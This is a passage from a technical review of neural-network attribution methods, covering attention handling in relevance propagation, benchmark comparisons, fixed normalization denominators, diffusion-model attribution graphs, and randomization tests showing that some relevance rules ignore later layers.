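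AttnLRP, a 2024 method, differs from RelP only in its treatment of attention. It propagates relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. Because a head multiplies weights by values, each receives half the relevance. The weights' half then passes through the softmax and is split equally between query and key. Arora and colleagues also tried a compromise, RelP+QK, which keeps RelP's other rules but uses the ordinary gradient for attention.

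In the one-head example, RelP produces the row with attention fixed, and RelP+QK produces the row with the ordinary gradient. AttnLRP assigns 3 and 0.5 to the values and 0.2 each to the key and the query. These scores add up to 3.9 instead of 7 because much of the relevance is lost in the softmax.

### The benchmark results

Arora and colleagues compared the three methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task. Each method ranks the attention heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, patches the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how strongly the model still favors the right answer, scaled so that the full model gets 1 and a fully patched model gets 0. The final score is the area under the curve of this measure as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking gets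 about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because a model with only the helpful components kept can favor the right answer more than the full model does.

| Task and model | Ordinary gradient | RelP | RelP+QK | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people, GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Identifying people, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| Identifying people, Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 1.46 |
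| Identifying people, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 1.88 |
| Addition, Llama | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| Subtraction, Llama | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.19 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Easier science questions, Gemma | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Easier science questions, Llama | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
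| Harder science questions, Llama | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

These are validation scores. AttnLRP did best of the three methods on nine of the 12 combinations. On the test set, it beat RelP by an average of 0.59 and RelP+QK by an average of 0.47. It also matched Integrated Gradients with ten steps, which averaged 1.30 and needed ten times as many backward passes.

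RelP did better than RelP+QK in eight of their 12 comparisons, but RelP+QK has the better average because of large gains on three: identifying people in GPT-2 small and Gemma, and multiple choice in Qwen. Restoring the ordinary gradient is therefore risky, because it greatly improves results on some tasks that depend on where heads attend but adds noise on others.

On GPT-2 small, RelP did no better than a random ranking. This makes sense because earlier research on this task found that some heads in that model help mainly by changing which name later heads attend to, and RelP blocks that path. The result is compatible with the correlation of 0.956, which came from a larger model and covered only MLP outputs, whereas the benchmark ranks heads and MLP blocks together.

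AttnLRP's large advantage over RelP+QK is harder to explain, because both let the gradient through the same paths and differ only in the halving. AttnLRP gives the query and key paths half as much weight as the value path, and it also weakens every path through attention relative to the one that skips the layer. These factors multiply over many layers, so an inaccurate gradient deep in the network may do less damage. This explanation is a guess from the formulas, and the benchmark doesn't test it.

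Preserving total relevance doesn't seem to be what helps. Arora and colleagues tried a softmax rule that does this, and it averaged 0.56, below RelP. GIM, which flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that its gradient doesn't vanish when one token gets nearly all the weight, averaged 1.31.

Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark's score depends mostly on large sets of components. On a second measure, which gives higher scores to small sets that still produce the right answer, the methods ranked in the same order, with AttnLRP at 0.43, RelP+QK at 0.29 and RelP at 0.26. All three scored well below the paper's own method, which learns its ranking by training and averaged 2.06. RelP may still suit finer work, since earlier studies found it effective for locating individual MLP neurons.

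### When the denominator matters

The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the denominator, because all three relevance methods fix it. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, provide direct evidence from a forward pass. They studied models that use full attention in some layers and linear attention, which takes less compute, in the others. Just before each full attention layer, a few of the first token's hidden values become enormous.

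They deleted the four largest of these values at the input to every full attention layer. In one version, the model recomputed its denominators as usual, so the remaining values grew, as in the example with 1 and 7. In the other, they fixed each denominator at its value before the deletion, so the remaining values entered the layer unchanged. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers on four tasks in which the model must find information in a text. In SWDE, for example, it must find facts in web pages.

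| Task | 340M, no deletion | 340M, deletion | 340M, deletion with denominator fixed | 1.3B, no deletion | 1.3B, deletion | 1.3B, deletion with denominator fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWDE | 30.47 | 2.34 | 29.69 | 53.12 | 41.41 | 19.53 |
| FDA | 38.28 | 2.34 | 7.03 | 64.84 | 16.41 | 10.94 |
| NQ | 19.53 | 3.12 | 9.38 | 26.56 | 11.72 | 21.09 |
| SQuAD | 27.34 | 10.16 | 14.84 | 43.75 | 46.09 | 37.50 |
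| Average | 28.91 | 4.49 | 15.23 | 47.07 | 28.91 | 22.27 |

For the model with 340 million parameters, nearly all of the damage on SWDE came from the rescaling. The percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each task has 128 questions and that the gap between 30.47% and 29.69% is a single question. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the rescaling instead offset part of the damage from the deletion on SWDE, and fixing the denominator made the loss about three times as large. On NQ, however, fixing the denominator helped the same model.

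Su and colleagues conclude that normalization changes the consequences of a deletion but doesn't account for all of the lost accuracy. Someone reading an attribution can't rely on a simple correction, because a method that holds denominators fixed would leave out an effect that is large in both models but has opposite signs in them.

The deleted values were extreme, though. Deleting four randomly chosen values instead left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 29.30% in the smaller model and 47.07% in the larger. Su and colleagues found no other four values of comparable size to delete as a control. The next largest four typically had a combined size of only 7% of the deleted ones in the smaller model and 17% in the larger. So a fixed denominator is probably a reasonable approximation for most features. The experiment also fixed only the denominators where the deletion happened and let the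 rest of the model respond normally, whereas an attribution graph fixes all of them.

### Putting attention back

AttnLRP restores the attention weights' contribution by changing the gradient rule. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the balance between the query, key and value routes through each attention head adjustable. The method starts from the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of the chosen next token and carries it back to the input in one pass. At each head, it combines the three routes using weights that add up to one. Putting all the weight on the value route would hold attention fixed.

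The value route is exactly linear once the attention pattern is fixed, but the query and key routes pass through the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues handle the softmax with the same approximation as AttnLRP. They acknowledge that the attributions then no longer add up to the score, but accept this because the approximation makes the gradient more stable.

The method's token scores were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, and then by keeping only those tokens. A measure combining the two tests is higher when removing the tokens hurts the prediction and keeping only them preserves it.

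| Method | Recalling facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Last layer's attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |

On questions about a passage, averaging the attention weights did nearly as well as the full method, so the attention pattern, which the fixed methods hold constant, was already a good guide to which words mattered. The comparison doesn't show how much the query and key routes contributed, because the full method differs from the others in several ways and because text with zeroed embeddings is unlike anything the model saw in training.

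Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed do not explain why a head attends from one token to another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a method called ACC++. For a given head and pair of tokens, ACC++ looks for the small set of directions in the residual stream that caused the head to attend from one to the other. It then traces which earlier components wrote those signals, using one forward pass and no replacement model. The resulting circuits could complement an attribution graph, which shows what information moved given the attention pattern.

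### Tracing features in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the fixed-attention approach to diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in steps. They use FLUX.1[schnell], which processes the prompt and the picture in separate streams that exchange information through shared attention. For one prompt and one denoising step, they fix the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators and replace the MLPs with transcoders. They leave LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean unchanged because it is already linear.

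The contributions to a chosen feature again add up exactly, and some now run from words to regions of the picture. A graph might show that a feature for "red" at one word contributed to a feature for a car's paintwork, but it wouldn't show why that part of the picture attended to that word.

Exactness is also hard to keep in practice. A full graph has about 10,000 nodes, so Mazur and colleagues sum each feature's contributions over all positions and drop the weakest nodes and edges. They warn that summing can hide contributions that cancel between positions. Pruning raises the average relative error by about four percentage points. Computing one graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU.

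Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs by strengthening, weakening or reversing features while the model generated a picture. Apart from the MLPs that contained the altered features, the model ran normally, so the attention patterns and denominators could also change. This test is stricter than one within the fixed model, because a graph that left out an important effect of attention could fail it.

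In ten of these experiments, people compared pictures made with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which. Five experiments had three raters each, who agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.71 to 0.80). One experiment tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour regardless of the prompt. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were only active at the same time.

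That last comparison supports the graphs' choice of features, and the probe study had no such control. But Mazur and colleagues found their cases by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, so the successes don't show how often a typical graph would lead to a useful intervention. Each graph also explains a single feature at one step, not the finished picture. The transcoders cover the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so the graphs leave out the 41 later blocks that every intervention's effect has to pass through.

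## When a changed backward pass stops describing the model

Masking the gradient at chosen features leaves the chain rule intact along every remaining path. Other methods change the backward rule at every unit in the network, usually to get cleaner maps than the plain gradient. Several of these rules produce maps that hardly depend on the network's later layers, even though those layers determine the final decision.

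### Discarding the negative part

In the first section's two-pixel network, the signal reaching the hidden features is (3, −1). Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU, changes it to (3, 0). The resulting map is (3, 9), the same as when h₂ is masked. For a single image, guided backpropagation therefore works as a mask, but the signs of the signal determine that mask at every layer, rather than a person choosing which features to leave out.

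Relevance propagation has a similar variant, the z⁺ rule, which shares out relevance among positive contributions only:

Rᵢ = Σₖ ( (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σⱼ (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ ) · Rₖ

The plus sign means that negative numbers become zero. In the two-pixel network, h₁ receives the whole score of 12 and h₂ receives nothing. The pixels get 4.8 and 7.2, compared with 2 and 10 under the basic rule.

Changing the predictor from 3h₁ − h₂ to h₁ − h₂ lowers the score to 2. The basic rule then gives (−2, 4), a very different map from before. The z⁺ rule gives (0.8, 1.2), which is its previous map divided by six.

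### The randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues randomized a classifier's weights from the output down, which can detect attribution maps that are insensitive to the later layers. If a map stays the same after the last layers have become random, it can't be explaining what those layers do. Sarpong and Commey describe a companion test that trains the network on shuffled labels and checks whether the map changes.

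In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) applied the first test to many more backward rules. They also found a bug in the original code that had left some guided backpropagation maps unchanged when early layers were randomized. With their own code, guided backpropagation still produced the same map after they randomized the last layer.

### Why repeated averaging erases the later layers

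For a given image, each backward step under the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix. The entry in row i and column k is the share of unit k's relevance that goes to unit i. No share is negative, and each column sums to one. If Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input and Zₙ to the layer nearest the output, the map is

R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · r

where r is the relevance at the output.

Each column of Z₁ is the map that one unit in the first hidden layer would produce on its own. Each column of Z₁Z₂ is a weighted average of those maps, so it lies between them. Multiplying by Z₃ averages the columns of Z₁Z₂ in the same way. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as arrows inside a cone that narrows with every multiplication until only one direction is left.

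A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank one, so it can be written as cγᵀ, where c is a single pattern over the pixels and γ is a list of numbers. Multiplying it by any vector r from the later layers gives (γ · r)c, so those layers can only scale the pattern or reverse its sign. Researchers usually rescale maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in scale.

In this hand-worked example, every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The table shows where a relevance of 1 ends up when it starts at each top unit.

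| Layers | Map from top unit 1 | Map from top unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.200, 0.800) |
| 2 | (0.440, 0.560) | (0.280, 0.720) |
| 4 | (0.350, 0.650) | (0.325, 0.675) |
| 8 | (0.334, 0.666) | (0.333, 0.667) |

After one layer, the two maps rank the two pixels in opposite order. After eight layers, they differ by less than 0.001 at each pixel. Relevances of 3 and −1 from the layers above give the map (0.668, 1.332), and relevances of −3 and 1 give the same map with the signs reversed.

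Negative entries can keep the arrows from lining up, but they don't always. With columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), each multiplication only rotates the arrows, so they stay at right angles however many layers there are. With columns (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the arrows still line up along the direction (1, −1).

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges if the matrices themselves approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes used in VGG-16, the product's columns became identical within the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

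Convolutions slow this convergence. A filter that covers one position mixes channels but not positions, so the columns converge only within each position. Overlapping filters spread the convergence across the image.

### Which methods failed

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network on 200 images in three ways. They randomized the weights from the output down and compared the maps before and after. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. In the third test, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, sent both back, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point the same way.

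| Method | What it sends back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (the basic relevance rule) | The ordinary gradient | Did not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative parts that affect each other | Did not converge |
| DeepLIFT with the two parts kept apart | Positive and negative parts separately | Converged |
| z⁺ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Positive contributions only | Converged |
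| Relevance with α = 2, β = 1 | Twice the positive shares minus the negative ones | Converged |
| Relevance with α = 5, β = 4 | Five times the positive shares minus four times the negative ones | Converged less on VGG-16, with noisy maps |
| PatternAttribution | Signals weighted by patterns estimated from data | Converged more slowly |
| Guided backpropagation, Deconv, RectGrad | Signals with negative or small values removed | Failed for a different reason |

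For the converging methods, the maps for the correct class and a random class were almost identical. Their structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, was very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine similarity for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999.

The best evidence for the explanation is the failure of the modified DeepLIFT, which Sixt and colleagues predicted from the theory before testing the method. The evidence for PatternAttribution is weaker, because they couldn't prove that it must converge and examined only one set of its patterns. Guided backpropagation isn't a linear function of the signal, so the matrix argument doesn't cover it, but they cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that it tends to reconstruct the input image.

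They also think that ignoring the later layers may not matter much for some applications. A map of Alzheimer's disease could still be useful if local details in the scan are enough to predict the disease. Ignoring those layers is a bigger problem for a map meant to exclude a confounder, because the features to remove are often in them.

### What this means for masked maps

The convergence argument doesn't apply to the masked gradients that Zhao and colleagues used for brain scans, because their mask affects a single layer and all the other matrices keep their positive and negative entries. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to the maps that Melander and colleagues made for groups of channels.

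A mask that keeps very few features can still make a map insensitive to the later layers. With h₂ masked in the two-pixel network, the gradient is the predictor's weight on h₁ multiplied by (1, 3), so every positive weight gives the same picture. With both features kept, changing the predictor from 3h₁ − h₂ to h₁ + h₂ changes the gradient from (1, 10) to (3, 2).

A mask that keeps k units limits the rank of the product to k. A map of one unit would therefore fail the randomization test, but that isn't a flaw if the map is meant to show what that unit detects. The HIV study kept 3,292 features, so its map doesn't have this problem.

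Anyone running the randomization test on such a map should keep the same mask throughout. The regression that selected the features includes the network's score, so repeating it after randomizing the weights would change the mask too.

Masked relevance behaves like the rule it uses. Under the basic rule in a ReLU network, it equals the masked gradient times the input and doesn't converge. Under the z⁺ rule, maps of different features can become indistinguishable. In the eight-layer example, one top unit could represent the disease and the other a confounder, and masking either would leave the same map.

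Achtibat and colleagues mostly combined several rules for their maps of photographs. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar combination, with the basic rule in the dense layers near the output and a mainly positive rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the brightness of different regions but not the details within them. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged across the whole image. A channel map made with such a combination may therefore show where the channel contributes more reliably than it shows which details the channel uses.

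### Replies from the developers of relevance propagation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, defend these rules in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that the randomization test disagrees with tests that change the image. When they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of a photograph one after another, the regions picked by guided backpropagation and several relevance rules mattered more to the prediction than those picked by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

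They give two reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. One is that two unrelated maps of random noise have almost no similarity under SSIM, so a method that output noise regardless of the network would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

A relevance map can also stay similar because randomizing the upper layers leaves some of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, and a faithful map will leave it out both before and after randomization. In ResNet34, randomizing one late layer barely changed the map because most of the signal passed through a skip connection. The network's outputs before and after were also strongly correlated, so a faithful map would stay similar.

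Strongly active units also tend to dominate the next layer whatever its weights are. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that the weaker group then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one after the weights are randomized. They conclude that the test should give only a yes or no answer about whether the weights affect the map.

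This is a good argument against ranking methods by the test, but it doesn't explain why the maps for different classes are nearly identical, since that comparison keeps the network's trained weights and changes only the class being explained. The blurring results are compatible with insensitivity to class. As Sixt and colleagues note, ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object, so a method could find the important regions by highlighting that object regardless of the class being explained.

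### Tests from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats relevance as spreading along many paths from the output to the input, each with a probability. Randomizing the upper layers immediately changed the distribution of paths, even for images whose maps stayed similar. This shows that the backward calculation depends on the weights, but much of that information is lost when the map adds up all the paths that reach each pixel. The paper acknowledges that the maps still fail.

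After complete randomization, the relevance maps for a vision transformer still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. For VGG-16, the highest correlation was 0.341, from a version of the basic rule with a stabilizing ε. Repeated averaging of positive shares can't explain the VGG-16 result, because that rule also keeps negative shares.

*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (Brocki and Chung, 2020) suggests a simpler cause. Many of these methods multiply by the input, which also kept the bird's outline visible in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

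Relevance rules still do well in tests that alter the image. In the same transformer, *Playing the Network Backward* removed pixels in order of score and measured how much of the prediction remained. AttnLRP scored 6.43 and the plain gradient 8.08, where lower is better.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion, however. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports selectivity, which measures how quickly a prediction falls as the highest-scoring parts of the input are removed. Lower is again better, and guided backpropagation scored 3.276 against 4.838 for Integrated Gradients. But random attributions scored 3.570, also better than Integrated Gradients, so a good result on this measure is weak evidence of faithfulness.

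Randomization results also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests the built-in maps of an image classifier. After full randomization, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. The high cosine similarity is misleading evidence of failure, because any two smooth maps without negative values tend to score high on this measure. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a similarity of 0.995, although they rank the two patches in opposite orders.

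### Inputs with known answers

Researchers can also test a map on an image built so that the important parts are known, as Khakzar and colleagues did with the ineffective patch described earlier. They used similar images to check whether maps change when a different class is chosen.

In one test, two patches each drive a different class, and the score measures how much the two classes' maps overlap. In another, a single patch drives one class and barely affects a second, and the score is the correlation, across images, between how strongly the two classes' maps highlight the patch. Lower is better in every column.

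| Method | Credit to an ineffective patch | Overlap with two patches | Correlation with one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 |

Guided backpropagation responded less to the class than the plain gradient did, which agrees with the randomization results. But the gradient gave even more credit to the ineffective patch, so a method can pass the randomization test and still produce an inaccurate map. The table doesn't include layer-wise relevance propagation.

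A fourth test used two patches, either of which was enough to produce the full output. Guided backpropagation scored highest at crediting both, at 0.703. Khakzar and colleagues warn against taking this as a strength, because the method also credits patches that do nothing.

Brocki and Chung placed black squares on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier to detect them, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. RectGrad gave every pixel in the squares a score of zero, because its last step multiplies by the pixel's value and black has the value zero. When Brocki and Chung left out that step, the squares appeared in the attribution map.

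Rescaling the pixel values only changed which parts of the image the method wrongly suppressed. In ImageNet photographs where middle grey had the value zero, it suppressed the feathers of great grey owls. These omissions were accidental, but someone can also deliberately make a map omit a feature that the model still uses, so an auditor needs the mask as well as the map.
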